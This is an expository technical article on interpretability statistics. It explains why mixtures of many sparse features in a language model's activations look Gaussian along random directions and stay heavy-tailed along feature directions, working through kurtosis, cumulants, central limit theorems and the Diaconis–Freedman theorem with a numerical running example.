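# Why dense mixtures of sparse features look Gaussian along generic directions

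## What does it mean for a direction to look Gaussian or heavy-tailed?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, every token has its own activation vector h, a list of m numbers that can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, want to know which directions in that space mean something. One direction might correspond to text in French, another to people's names. Most directions presumably correspond to nothing in particular.

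One way to examine a direction is to look at how the activations spread out along it. If u is a unit vector (a vector of length one) and h is a token's activation vector, the projection u·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Running a million tokens through the network gives a million projections, which we can plot as a histogram. Some histograms have the bell shape of the Gaussian (or normal) distribution. Others have a tall spike near zero and a scattering of values very far out, and statisticians call these heavy-tailed.

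Suppose the activation vector is a sum of many features, each absent from most inputs. A generic direction, chosen at random without regard to the features, picks up a little of every feature, and the claim is that its histogram will look Gaussian. The histogram should keep heavy tails along a direction that belongs to a single feature, because that direction picks up the feature at full strength. If both claims hold in a real network, the shape of a histogram is a clue to where the features lie, and researchers could look for features without knowing in advance what they are about.

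### The feature model

The claim depends on a model of what an activation vector contains:

h = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ = Σ sᵢdᵢ

The model has n features. Feature i has a fixed unit vector dᵢ, called its feature direction, and a value sᵢ that changes from input to input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied this model in small artificial networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later work, starts from the same model.

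There are some reasons to believe the hypothesis that networks store features as directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that linear operations make up the vast majority of a network's computation, and that a later layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature has its own direction. The value sᵢ can be a complicated, nonlinear function of the text, as long as the step from the values to the vector is linear. Defining "feature" is harder (the same researchers considered three definitions and were tentative even about the one they preferred), but the statistical argument depends only on the values and the directions.

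It also needs the features to be sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs and active (nonzero) with some small probability p. In the standard examples from language, hardly any tokens refer to Martin Luther King, and most are not part of a clause about music. If all n features have the same p, the expected number active on one input is k = np, called the active number.

A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents n > m features, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, because a projection onto dᵢ also picks up any overlapping features active on the same input. This interference can be small, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space and sparse features are seldom active together. Elhage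 and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon, when each feature was zero 90% of the time.

Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition of superposition, which also requires that some decoder can recover each feature's value from h to a stated accuracy. The argument about histograms does not depend on that condition, because it concerns only how the sum behaves.

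### How heavy is a heavy tail?

The variance of a projection is its average squared distance from its mean. It measures how wide a histogram is but not what shape it has, and a sparse feature can have the same variance as a Gaussian while looking nothing like one. The usual measure of the difference is the excess kurtosis. With E for the average over inputs and μ for the mean of x,

excess kurtosis of x = E[(x − μ)⁴] / (E[(x − μ)²])² − 3.

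The fourth power gives great weight to values far from the mean. For a Gaussian of any width, the ratio is exactly 3, so subtracting 3 gives it an excess kurtosis of zero. Some authors leave out the subtraction and report 3 for a Gaussian. Distributions with a central spike and heavy tails usually have positive excess kurtosis, while flat ones, such as the uniform distribution, have negative excess kurtosis.

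*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000), a tutorial on separating mixed signals, gives two cautions about excess kurtosis. A few non-Gaussian distributions also have an excess kurtosis of zero, so a value of zero does not prove that a histogram is Gaussian. A handful of extreme observations, which may be errors, can also determine the value computed from a sample.

For a single sparse feature the calculation takes only a few lines. Let s be zero with probability 1 − p. With probability p, let it take an amplitude from a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1. Then:

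- The mean of s is 0, because positive and negative amplitudes balance.
- The variance is E[s²] = p × 1 = p, because only active inputs contribute.
- The fourth moment is E[s⁴] = p × 3 = 3p, because a unit Gaussian has fourth moment 3.
- The ratio is 3p/p² = 3/p, so the excess kurtosis is 3/p − 3.

A feature that is always active (p = 1) is Gaussian, so the formula gives an excess kurtosis of zero. Excess kurtosis rises to 27 at p = 0.1 and 597 at p = 0.005, because the rare active values supply all of the variance. At p = 0.005 the standard deviation of s is only about 0.07, so an ordinary active value of size 1 is about 14 standard deviations from the mean. About one input in 280 falls more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with about one in 1.7 million for a Gaussian.

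The amplitudes need not be Gaussian for excess kurtosis to grow as 1/p. Elhage and colleagues used toy features whose active values were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which gives an excess kurtosis of roughly 1.8/p for small p. The shape of the amplitude distribution changes only the constant, because the 1/p growth comes from sparsity alone.

### Mixtures and their sources

The central limit theorem is the reason to expect a mixture of features to be distributed differently from the individual features. If you add up many independent random quantities, and none of them dominates the total, the sum is close to Gaussian, more or less regardless of how the individual quantities are distributed. For example, the sum of a hundred dice rolls has a bell-shaped distribution, although a single roll has a flat one.

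Mixing just two independent variables can halve the excess kurtosis. Hyvärinen and Oja use the fourth cumulant, E[x⁴] − 3(E[x²])² for a variable of mean zero, which equals the excess kurtosis when the variance is 1. The fourth cumulants of independent variables add, and scaling a variable by α multiplies its fourth cumulant by α⁴. Suppose two independent sources have variance 1 and the same excess kurtosis K, and are mixed as (x₁ + x₂)/√2, which also has variance 1. Each source contributes K/4, so the mixture has excess kurtosis K/2. Two features with an excess kurtosis of 597 each would give a mixture with about 298. That is still very far from the Gaussian value of 0, and finding how much further it falls with thousands of features and unequal weights requires a separate calculation.

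Signal processing researchers used this observation long before anyone applied it to language models. In the cocktail-party problem, two people talk at once in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of the two voices. Blind source separation tries to recover the voices from the recordings alone. Hyvärinen and Oja explain the reasoning behind one popular method, independent component analysis (ICA). A sum of two independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than either signal, so ICA looks for the weighted combination of the recordings that is farthest from Gaussian, and that combination will be one of the voices.

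A sum of independent sources is not always more Gaussian than each source. If one source is Gaussian and the other heavy-tailed, their sum is less Gaussian than the first. In *Notion of Information and Independent Component Analysis*, Radojicic, Nordhausen and Oja (2020) call the appeal to the central limit theorem heuristic and set out to clarify the connections between independence and non-Gaussianity, which they describe as somewhat vague. This vagueness matters little for sparse features with finite fourth moments, because their excess kurtoses are all positive and the addition rule for cumulants is exact.

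Statisticians reached a similar idea while looking for ways to display data. In projection pursuit, a computer chooses which low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data to show. According to Diaconis and Salzman (2008), in *Projection pursuit for discrete data*, Kruskal introduced the technique, Friedman and Tukey developed it, and the first scores for "interesting" projections were ad hoc. Diaconis and Freedman (1984), in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, then proved that most projections are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions. We should therefore expect a randomly chosen direction to give a Gaussian view, and the views special to a particular data set are the ones far from Gaussian. Huber (1985), in *Projection Pursuit*, surveyed the search for interesting projections. Diaconis and Salzman credit him with his own version of the principle, that a projection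 is uninformative if it looks random, in the sense of having high entropy. At a fixed scale, high-entropy distributions are approximately Gaussian.

Diaconis and Freedman showed that many kinds of high-dimensional data, not only sums of sparse features, have Gaussian projections in most directions. Finding such projections in a network is therefore consistent with the feature model but does little to distinguish it from other models.

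For neural networks, the idea appears in a footnote to *Toy Models of Superposition*. The footnote concerns generative models, such as image generators, whose designers often assume that the internal variables are Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues remark that sparse variables are very non-Gaussian, but that a superposition of many of them will "gradually look more Gaussian" by the central limit theorem. They suggest that a Gaussian assumption might therefore push such models into superposition. The paper also lists as an open question whether a statistical test can catch superposition.

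A year later, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their main subject was the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. In an appendix, they reason that interference from other active features should be roughly normal, so features should stand out by their heavy tails. Liu and Han (2026) use much the same intuition to search for interpretable directions in *ICA Lens*.

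### Why the shape of a histogram might matter

In many networks, the coordinates offer little help in finding features. The main example is a transformer's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains that every operation reads from or writes to this vector through a matrix that training can set freely. If we rotated all the activation vectors and adjusted the matrices to compensate, the network would compute the same function in different coordinates. By this reasoning, the 17th coordinate is no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction.

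The histogram of activations projected onto a direction does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Applying the same rotation R to the direction u and the activation vector h leaves the projection unchanged, (Ru)·(Rh) = u·h, so a heavy-tailed direction stays heavy-tailed. Departure from Gaussianity can therefore distinguish a direction even in a space where no choice of axes seems better than another.

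Variance is also independent of coordinates, but we can always rescale the data so that every direction has variance 1, which is called whitening. Directions can then differ only in the shape of their histograms. If the whitened data were jointly Gaussian, the histograms would have the same shape in every direction. Hyvärinen and Oja show that this makes it impossible to unmix Gaussian sources from their statistics alone, because after whitening, every rotation of the answer fits the data equally well.

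Trained transformers are less symmetric than the theory suggests. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that a few coordinates of the residual stream had extreme values, which disappeared when they viewed the same activations in a randomly rotated basis. They suspected the cause was Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. A follow-up experiment, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, supports this explanation. In two otherwise identical models of 12 million parameters, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent, which doesn't rescale updates this way. These outlying coordinates are a side effect of training and aren't necessarily features.

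Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also measured a different kurtosis. They computed it across the entries of each token's vector and then averaged over tokens, whereas the kurtosis of a projection is computed across inputs for a single direction.

### A running example

We can use a numerical example to check how far the argument holds. Suppose a layer has m = 1,000 dimensions, close to the 1,024 of Pythia-410M, one of the small language models that Cunningham and colleagues studied. It has n = 20,000 independent features, each active with probability p = 0.005, so k = 100 are active on an average input. Their directions are random unit vectors, fixed across inputs. Each active feature's amplitude is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

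Real features are unlikely to be this simple. Some are common and others very rare, some have much larger amplitudes, and features that belong to the same topic tend to occur together. Many may take only positive values. Leaving out these complications makes the example favourable to the claim and simple enough to work out by hand.

The number of active features varies from input to input with a standard deviation of about 10, so nearly every input has between 70 and 130. Each feature has variance 0.005. Because the features are independent and have mean zero, the mean squared length of h is the sum of their variances, 20,000 × 0.005 = 100, or 0.1 for each of the 1,000 dimensions. The dot product of two feature directions is typically about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, in size, and a little under 0.2 for the closest of the 200 million pairs. Each feature alone has an excess kurtosis of 597.

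## Why does a random direction look Gaussian when many features are active?

The activation vector is h = Σ sᵢdᵢ, so its projection onto a unit vector u is a weighted sum of the feature values:

u·h = Σ cᵢsᵢ, where cᵢ = u·dᵢ.

The coefficient cᵢ measures how strongly u aligns with feature i. It is fixed once we choose u, while the values sᵢ change from input to input. In the running example, a typical coefficient has a magnitude of about 0.03 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. About 100 of the 20,000 features are active on an ordinary input, and each adds its amplitude times its coefficient to u·h. Each value in the histogram of u·h is therefore a sum of about 100 small contributions, from a set of features that differs between inputs.

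### Cumulants of a weighted sum

The earlier calculation with two sources relied on the fact that the fourth cumulants of independent variables add. Fourth moments do not. For variables of mean zero, E[(x + y)⁴] = E[x⁴] + 6E[x²]E[y²] + E[y⁴], and subtracting three times the squared variance is what removes the cross term. Cumulants of every order add in the same way, and the derivation is short:

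- If x and y are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so E[e^{t(x+y)}] = E[e^{tx}] · E[e^{ty}].
- Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.
- Expanding the logarithm in powers of t gives log E[e^{tx}] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2! + κ₃t³/3! + κ₄t⁴/4! + …, and the numbers κᵣ are the cumulants of x.
- The logarithms add for every t, so each cumulant of x + y is the sum of the cumulants of x and y.

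The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. The third is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. The fourth divided by the squared variance, κ₄/κ₂², is the excess kurtosis. Multiplying x by a constant c multiplies κᵣ by cʳ. For a Gaussian the expansion stops at t², so every cumulant after the second is zero.

*Theory of Financial Risk*, a textbook by Bouchaud and Potters, uses this rule to explain the central limit theorem. If we add N independent copies of a variable and rescale the sum to variance 1, the r-th cumulant scales as N^(1 − r/2). Excess kurtosis falls as 1/N, and higher cumulants fall faster. As N grows, only the mean and variance remain, so the distribution approaches a Gaussian.

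A projection has unequal weights, but the rule covers those too. With vᵢ for the variance of sᵢ,

excess kurtosis of u·h = Σ cᵢ⁴κ₄(sᵢ) / (Σ cᵢ²vᵢ)².

This formula is exact for any direction as long as the features are independent. If they also share one distribution, with variance v and excess kurtosis γ, then κ₄(sᵢ) = γv². The variances cancel, and the excess kurtosis along u is γ · Σcᵢ⁴/(Σcᵢ²)². The fraction is 1 if only one cᵢ is nonzero and 1/n if all n have equal magnitude.

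### What random coefficients give

For a direction chosen at random, the coefficients are not equal, but we know how they vary. The squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry the mean square of any one coordinate is 1/m. This holds along every axis, including the axis dᵢ. In a high-dimensional space a single coordinate of a random unit vector is also close to Gaussian, which makes its fourth moment about 3/m². In the running example, with m = 1,000 and n = 20,000:

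- Σcᵢ² is about n/m = 20.
- Σcᵢ⁴ is about 3n/m² = 0.06.
- The fraction is 0.06/20² = 0.00015, which is 3/n.
- The excess kurtosis of the projection is about 597 × 0.00015 = 0.09.

Each feature has an excess kurtosis of 597, but a random mixture of all of them has an excess kurtosis of 0.09. This value varies by only about 1% from one random direction to the next because the mixture has 20,000 coefficients, and it doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

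In a trained network the feature directions are not random. Their arrangement doesn't change the average of the numerator, because the average of cᵢ⁴ over random u is the same for any unit vector dᵢ. It can affect the denominator, though. If the features are concentrated in a small part of the space, some directions have much more variance than others, and a single number no longer describes them all.

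### The active number decides

The general result is an excess kurtosis of about 3γ/n, which makes it look as though a large number of features is what produces the Gaussian shape. But γ depends on sparsity. For Gaussian amplitudes γ = 3/p − 3, and substituting gives

3γ/n = 9/(np) − 9/n ≈ 9/k.

One factor of 3 comes from the spread of the coefficients and the other from the spread of the amplitudes. The only remaining quantity is k, the number of active features.

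| Features (n) | Probability active (p) | Active number (k) | Excess kurtosis of one feature | Excess kurtosis along a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 100 | 597 | 0.09 |
| 200,000 | 0.0005 | 100 | 5,997 | 0.09 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.00005 | 100 | 59,997 | 0.09 |
| 20,000 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 57 | 0.009 |

If there were a hundred times as many features and each were active a hundredth as often, the distribution along a random direction would stay the same, because about 100 features would still contribute to each input. A network with millions of features can have visibly non-Gaussian projections if only a handful are active at a time, or if a few have much larger norms than the rest.

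Other amplitude distributions change the 9 but not the dependence on k. The numerator is three times the ratio of the amplitude's fourth moment to the square of its second moment. If active features always have size 1, with either sign, the rule is 3/k. It is 5.4/k for the uniform amplitudes of the toy models and 18/k for Laplace amplitudes, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) found the same dependence on k in a different problem, how reliably a linear readout can recover features. Suppose k features with values of at most 1 are active, and we project onto the direction of an inactive feature. If the directions are random, the probability that interference exceeds ε is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2k). A Gaussian with variance k/m satisfies the same tail bound, and k/m = 0.1 is also the variance of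 a random projection in the running example. The total number of features enters Vompa's overall guarantee only because it has to hold for all the feature directions at once.

Vompa also ran simulations with 2 to 24 active features in 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials per setting. A Gaussian estimate of the readout's failure rate came close to the observed rate as failures became rare. But the theory behind the estimate treats the directions as random, and that randomness contributes to the Gaussian shape, so the agreement is only indirect evidence about the histogram along one fixed direction of a trained network.

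### Lindeberg's condition

A small excess kurtosis is not proof of a Gaussian, as Hyvärinen and Oja warned. For that we need a central limit theorem that allows the terms to have different distributions, since the coefficients differ. The standard one is Lindeberg's. Write B² = Σcᵢ²vᵢ for the variance of the projection, and suppose the features have mean zero (if they don't, subtract the means). Lindeberg's condition is that for every ε > 0,

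(1/B²) · Σ E[(cᵢsᵢ)², counting only inputs where |cᵢsᵢ| > εB] → 0.

The share of the sum's variance that comes from contributions large compared with the sum's standard deviation must tend to zero. When this holds, the sum, rescaled to variance 1, converges in distribution to a Gaussian.

Lindeberg's condition concerns how large a term's contribution is when it occurs. People often summarise it as "no single term may dominate", which is easy to misread for sparse features as a statement about each term's share of the variance. In the running example, even the feature with the largest coefficient supplies less than 0.1% of the variance of a random projection, but that share is small partly because the feature is inactive on 99.5% of inputs. When a typical feature is active, it contributes about 0.03, a tenth of the projection's standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32. In general the ratio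 is about 1/√k.

With k = 100, contributions larger than half a standard deviation account for about 8% of the variance, and those larger than a full standard deviation account for about 0.1%. If n grows while p shrinks so that k stays at 1, each feature's share of the variance goes to zero, but contributions larger than a standard deviation still account for about 86% of the total. So Lindeberg's condition fails, and the projection never becomes Gaussian however many features we add.

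### How large is the error?

Lindeberg's theorem concerns a limit, and a network has some particular number of active features. The Berry–Esseen theorem covers finite sums. For independent terms of mean zero, the gap between the cumulative distribution of the rescaled sum and that of a Gaussian is at most

C · Σ E|cᵢsᵢ|³ / B³

at every point. According to Pinelis (2013), in *On the nonuniform Berry–Esseen bound*, the best constant then available for terms with different distributions was C = 0.56. The average cubed size of a unit Gaussian is about 1.6, and it appears twice in this calculation, once for the amplitudes and once for the coefficients. The ratio of sums comes to about 2.55/√k, or 0.25 in the running example, and the bound is 0.14.

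So the theorem guarantees only that the share of inputs below any given value is within 14 percentage points of the Gaussian share. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one percentage point would take about 20,000 active features. A better constant would hardly help. For identically distributed terms, *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities* (Shevtsova, 2011) lowered the constant to 0.4748, and Esseen had shown that no constant below 0.4097 can work. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, 2026) proved that Esseen's value is enough once the number of terms passes 2⌈exp(10¹⁷)⌉.

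The actual error in the running example is much smaller, about 0.2 percentage points. The Berry–Esseen bound is loose here because it must hold even for the worst distributions and coefficients, which don't occur with a random direction.

### Why random coefficients do better

Klartag and Sodin (2010), in *Variations on the Berry-Esseen theorem*, asked what happens for most choices of coefficients. Take independent variables X₁, …, Xₙ with mean 0 and variance 1, not necessarily with the same distribution, and let δ⁴ be the average of their fourth moments. Choose coefficients θ₁, …, θₙ at random, uniformly among those whose squares add to 1. Then for all but a fraction ρ of the choices,

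error ≤ C · log²(1/ρ) · δ⁴/n,

where C is a universal constant. The error falls as 1/n, compared with 1/√n in the Berry–Esseen theorem.

Skewness is one of two reasons why the error can remain of order 1/√n when the coefficients are equal. The first correction to the Gaussian approximation is proportional to the third cumulant of the sum, Σθᵢ³κ₃(Xᵢ). If every variable has the same third cumulant κ₃ and every coefficient is 1/√n, the n terms add up to κ₃/√n. Random coefficients have random signs, and cubing preserves those signs, so most of the sum cancels. The n terms, each of size about n^(−3/2), then give a total of order √n · n^(−3/2) = 1/n. Random signs don't produce this cancellation in the fourth cumulant, because θᵢ⁴ is always positive, so it remains as the main source of error.

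This matters for features that take only positive values. If we replace the amplitudes in the running example with their absolute values, each feature has a skewness (κ₃ divided by the variance to the power 3/2) of about 22. Their sum with equal positive weights has a skewness of 0.16, enough to shift the cumulative distribution by about one percentage point near the centre. Along a random direction, the skewness is typically only about 0.004 in magnitude and can be positive or negative.

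The other obstacle is that sums of discrete variables can land on a grid. If we add n coin flips worth +1 or −1 with equal weights, the total is exactly zero with probability about √(2/(πn)) for even n. The distribution function therefore jumps by that amount at zero, and a smooth curve cannot match the jump. Unequal coefficients break up the grid by spreading out the possible totals. Klartag and Sodin also give explicit coefficients that avoid both problems by repeating the pattern 1, √2, −1, −√2, suitably rescaled. The alternating signs cancel the third cumulants, and the irrational ratio keeps the totals off a grid.

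The running example has neither obstacle, because its amplitudes are symmetric and continuous. Johnston (2023), in *A fast Berry-Esseen theorem under minimal density assumptions*, proved that the error is of order 1/n even with equal weights if the variables are symmetric and have a finite fourth moment and a density on at least some interval. Equal weights are the best case for excess kurtosis, giving γ/n, compared with 3γ/n for random weights. Putting all the weight on one variable leaves the sum as non-Gaussian as that variable, so Ayvazyan and Ulyanov (2021), in *A multivariate CLT for «typical» weighted sums with rate of convergence*, can't be right in general to call equal weights the worst case.

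To apply Klartag and Sodin's theorem to sparse features, we divide each feature by its standard deviation. With Gaussian amplitudes, the fourth moment becomes 3/p, so δ⁴/n = 3/(np) = 3/k. The error again depends on the active number k, not the total number of features. The same scaling works for the other bounds because it makes the r-th absolute moment grow as p^(1 − r/2), which combines with the matching power of n in each theorem to give a power of np. Rates of 1/√n and 1/n for ordinary variables therefore become 1/√k and 1/k for sparse ones.

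The theorem may not apply to a trained network. If the feature directions are random, the coefficients cᵢ are (after rescaling) spread almost uniformly over the n-dimensional sphere, as Klartag and Sodin assume. But a trained network has one fixed set of directions, so as u varies, the coefficients cover only an m-dimensional slice of the n-dimensional space. That slice might lie among the exceptions that the theorem allows. The cumulant formula is more useful here because we can evaluate it for any set of coefficients.

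### The next correction

Klartag and Sodin don't give a value for their constant, so their theorem establishes a rate but not a number. Later work on typical weighted sums supplies one. In their survey of the subject, Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2023), in *Asymptotic Expansions and two-sided Bounds in Randomized Central Limit Theorems*, describe a corrected curve for identically distributed variables with zero third moment and finite fifth moment. With Φ for the cumulative distribution of a unit Gaussian and φ for its density, it is

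G(x) = Φ(x) − γ/(8(n + 2)) · (x³ − 3x)φ(x).

The factor γ/(8n) is the excess kurtosis 3γ/n divided by 24, so the rule derived from cumulants determines the shape of the whole curve to this order. In the running example the factor is 0.0037. G and Φ differ most at about 0.74 standard deviations from the mean, by 0.2 percentage points. The error remaining after the correction, averaged over random coefficients, is of order n^(−3/2), or k^(−3/2) for sparse features.

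For skewed variables, Bobkov and colleagues report that no single curve can achieve an average error smaller than order 1/n. This makes sense because the skewness left after cancellation varies in size and sign across directions, so a correction that suits one direction will be wrong for another.

All of these results assume finite third or fourth moments. *Berry-Esseen bounds for typical weighted sums* (Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze, 2017) drops this assumption for independent and identically distributed variables with mean zero and finite variance. Sums with equal coefficients may then approach a Gaussian arbitrarily slowly. With random coefficients, the average error is at most of order √(log n / n), provided we compare the sum with a Gaussian whose width varies with the length of the vector (X₁, …, Xₙ). Vector lengths are also central to Diaconis and Freedman's theorem, which gives a Gaussian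 without assuming independent features.

### The centre and the tails

An error of 0.2 percentage points is negligible near the middle of the histogram, where the probabilities are tens of per cent. But a Gaussian puts fewer than one input in a million beyond five standard deviations, so with an absolute error of that size, the true tail could be thousands of times heavier. The figures below for one and two standard deviations come from the correction above, and the rest come from a saddlepoint approximation, which uses all the cumulants together.

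| Distance from the mean (standard deviations) | Inputs per million beyond it, Gaussian | Inputs per million beyond it, random direction in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 317,300 | 313,700 |
| 2 | 45,500 | 46,300 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 3,300 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 0.000003 | 0.0003 |

Out to two standard deviations, the distribution along a random direction is nearly the same as a Gaussian. Beyond three, it has about a fifth more inputs than a Gaussian, beyond five more than four times as many, and beyond seven about a hundred times as many. Still, only 2.6 inputs per million lie beyond five standard deviations, compared with roughly 3,600 for the values of a single feature. Hardly anyone would notice the difference from a Gaussian by eye in a histogram of a million tokens. A statistical test would detect it, because the sampling error of excess kurtosis is about √(24/N) for N independent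 inputs. For a million inputs that is 0.005, far less than the direction's excess kurtosis of 0.09. With 10,000 inputs the error is 0.05, and the test would often miss the difference.

How far out the Gaussian approximation holds also depends on k. At z standard deviations, excess kurtosis changes the tail probability by a proportion of roughly (9/k) · z⁴/24. This is small only while z is well below k^(1/4), which is about 3.2 for k = 100. *Absolute deviations of the binomial about a prescribed centre* (2026) describes Cramér's classical large-deviation result that, for sums of N bounded variables, the Gaussian estimate of tail probabilities holds up to distances small compared with N^(1/6). When the third cumulant is zero, this becomes N^(1/4), the same exponent as above. Because of the fourth root, a network would need sixteen times as many active features to double the range over which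 a random direction looks Gaussian.

Pinelis discusses a version of the Berry–Esseen bound that is tighter by a factor of 1 + z³ at z standard deviations from the mean. Gaussian tail probabilities shrink far faster than 1/z³, so even this bound doesn't show that the far tails are Gaussian.

Real amplitudes may have heavier tails than the Gaussian ones in the example, which can change how a projection reaches extreme values. *The Method of Cumulants for the Normal Approximation* (2021) explains that when heavy-tailed variables are added, many terms together produce the moderately large sums, but a sum far in the tail is most likely caused by one very large term. A random direction could then look Gaussian on all but a few inputs in a million, and on those few its value would mostly reflect a single feature.

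## Is it the sum within one input or the spread over inputs that produces the Gaussian?

A histogram over many inputs can look Gaussian even when no single input's value is a sum of contributions. In the running example, the Gaussian shape therefore need not come from the sum of about 100 small contributions within each input.

### One feature at a time

Suppose a layer has m = 1,000 dimensions and 1,000 features whose directions are mutually perpendicular. Each input activates exactly one feature, always with value 1, and all features are active equally often. The activation vector h is then the direction dᵢ of the active feature, so the projection u·h is u·dᵢ, which is the i-th coordinate of u when the feature directions are the axes. The histogram of u·h over inputs is therefore a histogram of the 1,000 coordinates of u.

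These coordinates look Gaussian because we can produce a random unit vector by drawing m independent Gaussian numbers and dividing them all by the length of the vector they form, which is nearly always close to √m. The exact density of a single coordinate x also shows this. It is proportional to (1 − x²)^((m − 3)/2), and setting x = z/√m gives (1 − z²/m)^((m − 3)/2), which approaches e^(−z²/2) as m grows. Bobkov and colleagues prove that the density of z differs from the Gaussian density by at most a constant times e^(−z²/8)/m. In this model, the Gaussian shape comes entirely from the random choice of u.

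In *A Concentration Theorem for Projections*, Dasgupta, Hsu and Verma (2012) illustrate nearly the same case with a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle or tetrahedron to higher dimensions. They project the 1,001 corners of a 1,000-dimensional simplex onto a random plane, plot the result beside 1,001 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, and ask the reader to guess which is which.

Along a feature's own direction, the projection is 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 on the rest, so its excess kurtosis is about 995. With only one feature active at a time, the model's projections therefore form a bell curve along random directions and have very heavy tails along feature directions.

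Summing many features within one input brings the distribution closer to a Gaussian. With one feature at a time, a million tokens share only 1,000 distinct projection values, and the cumulative distribution typically differs from the Gaussian by two or three percentage points, compared with 0.2 in the running example. The excess kurtosis averages −0.006 but varies by about 0.15 from one random direction to the next, as it would for samples of 1,000 Gaussian numbers. Along a direction whose coordinates on the feature axes are all +1/√m or −1/√m, the projection takes only two values when one feature is active at a time. If 100 features were active on each input with random signs, the same direction would give a bell curve.

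### The Diaconis–Freedman theorem

The theorem that Diaconis and Freedman proved in 1984 covers both models. Meckes (2009), in *Approximation of projections of random vectors*, restates it for a list of data vectors in m dimensions, where the number of vectors and m both grow. It has two conditions, for some fixed σ² > 0 and every ε > 0:

- **Nearly equal lengths.** The share of vectors whose squared length differs from σ²m by more than εm tends to zero.
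- **Nearly orthogonal pairs.** The share of pairs whose dot product is larger than εm in magnitude tends to zero.

For all but a vanishing fraction of unit vectors u, the histogram of the projections onto u converges to a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ².

For a fixed activation vector x and a random unit vector u, symmetry gives u·x the same distribution as the length of x times one coordinate of u, which is nearly Gaussian with variance ‖x‖²/m. If all the activation vectors have about the same length, their projections onto u all have about the same chance of falling in a given interval. Averaged over u, the share of inputs whose projections fall in that interval is therefore close to the Gaussian probability.

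A real histogram has one fixed u, though, and the share of inputs in an interval could be far from its average over u. How much the share varies with u depends on pairs of inputs. If x and y are perpendicular, u·x and u·y are nearly independent. When most pairs are nearly perpendicular, the fluctuations average out, and almost every u gives nearly the same histogram.

Arnese and Lacker (2026), in *Approximate independence of typical marginals of high-dimensional probability measures*, describe the same step in terms of rotations. They credit Sudakov with the observation that most rotations of a high-dimensional distribution are close to its average over all rotations, and note that nothing comparable holds for shuffling the coordinates. A randomly chosen coordinate axis therefore has no such guarantee, and in the one-feature model every feature axis is an exception.

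The vectors need little randomness for most projections to look Gaussian. Bobkov and colleagues consider vectors whose coordinates are √2 cos(jω) and √2 sin(jω) for j = 1, 2, …, m/2. A single random angle ω determines the whole vector, so the data lie on a closed curve. Every vector has length exactly √m, and most projections are approximately Gaussian, with an average error of at most a constant times log m/√m.

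Data in tight clusters can violate the orthogonality condition. Suppose half the vectors lie near a point a and the other half near −a. Vectors from the same cluster have large positive dot products, vectors from opposite clusters have large negative ones, and a typical histogram has two bumps. Dasgupta and colleagues give two well-separated clusters as a case where their theorem is uninformative. A large mean shared by all the vectors also makes every pair overlap, but it only shifts the histogram, and we can subtract it.

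### The converse

Dümbgen and Zerial (2011) proved in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions* that both conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If most directions give approximately the same Gaussian, the lengths must be nearly equal and most pairs must be nearly orthogonal.

Suppose the activation vectors follow a Gaussian distribution confined to three of the 1,000 dimensions. Every projection is exactly Gaussian, even though the vectors' lengths vary a great deal and most pairs of vectors overlap. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns projections that follow the same Gaussian, because here the widths differ from direction to direction. Whitening the activations removes this exception.

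*Conditional Central Limit Theorems for Gaussian Projections* (Reeves, 2016) measures the length condition by the average deviation of the squared length from its mean, and the overlap condition by the root-mean-square dot product of two independent inputs. If we divide both by the mean squared length, the overlap is at least 1/√m, or 0.0316 for m = 1,000. It equals this minimum in the one-feature model and is 0.0324 in the running example, so both models spread their vectors about as evenly as the space allows. They differ in length variation, which is 0 in the one-feature model and about 0.14 in the running example.

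### How close to a Gaussian?

The theorem concerns a limit, and Meckes gives explicit bounds for finite m. If we pool the projections from all directions into one histogram, its Wasserstein distance to a Gaussian is at most σ(A + 2)/(m − 1), where A is the average of |‖h‖²/σ² − m|. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance we would have to move the values to turn one distribution into the other.

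If we give the features in the one-feature model random signs, so that the mean is zero, A is 0 and the bound is 0.002 standard deviations. The bound is looser in the running example, about 0.14 standard deviations, because sums of 100 active features vary in length.

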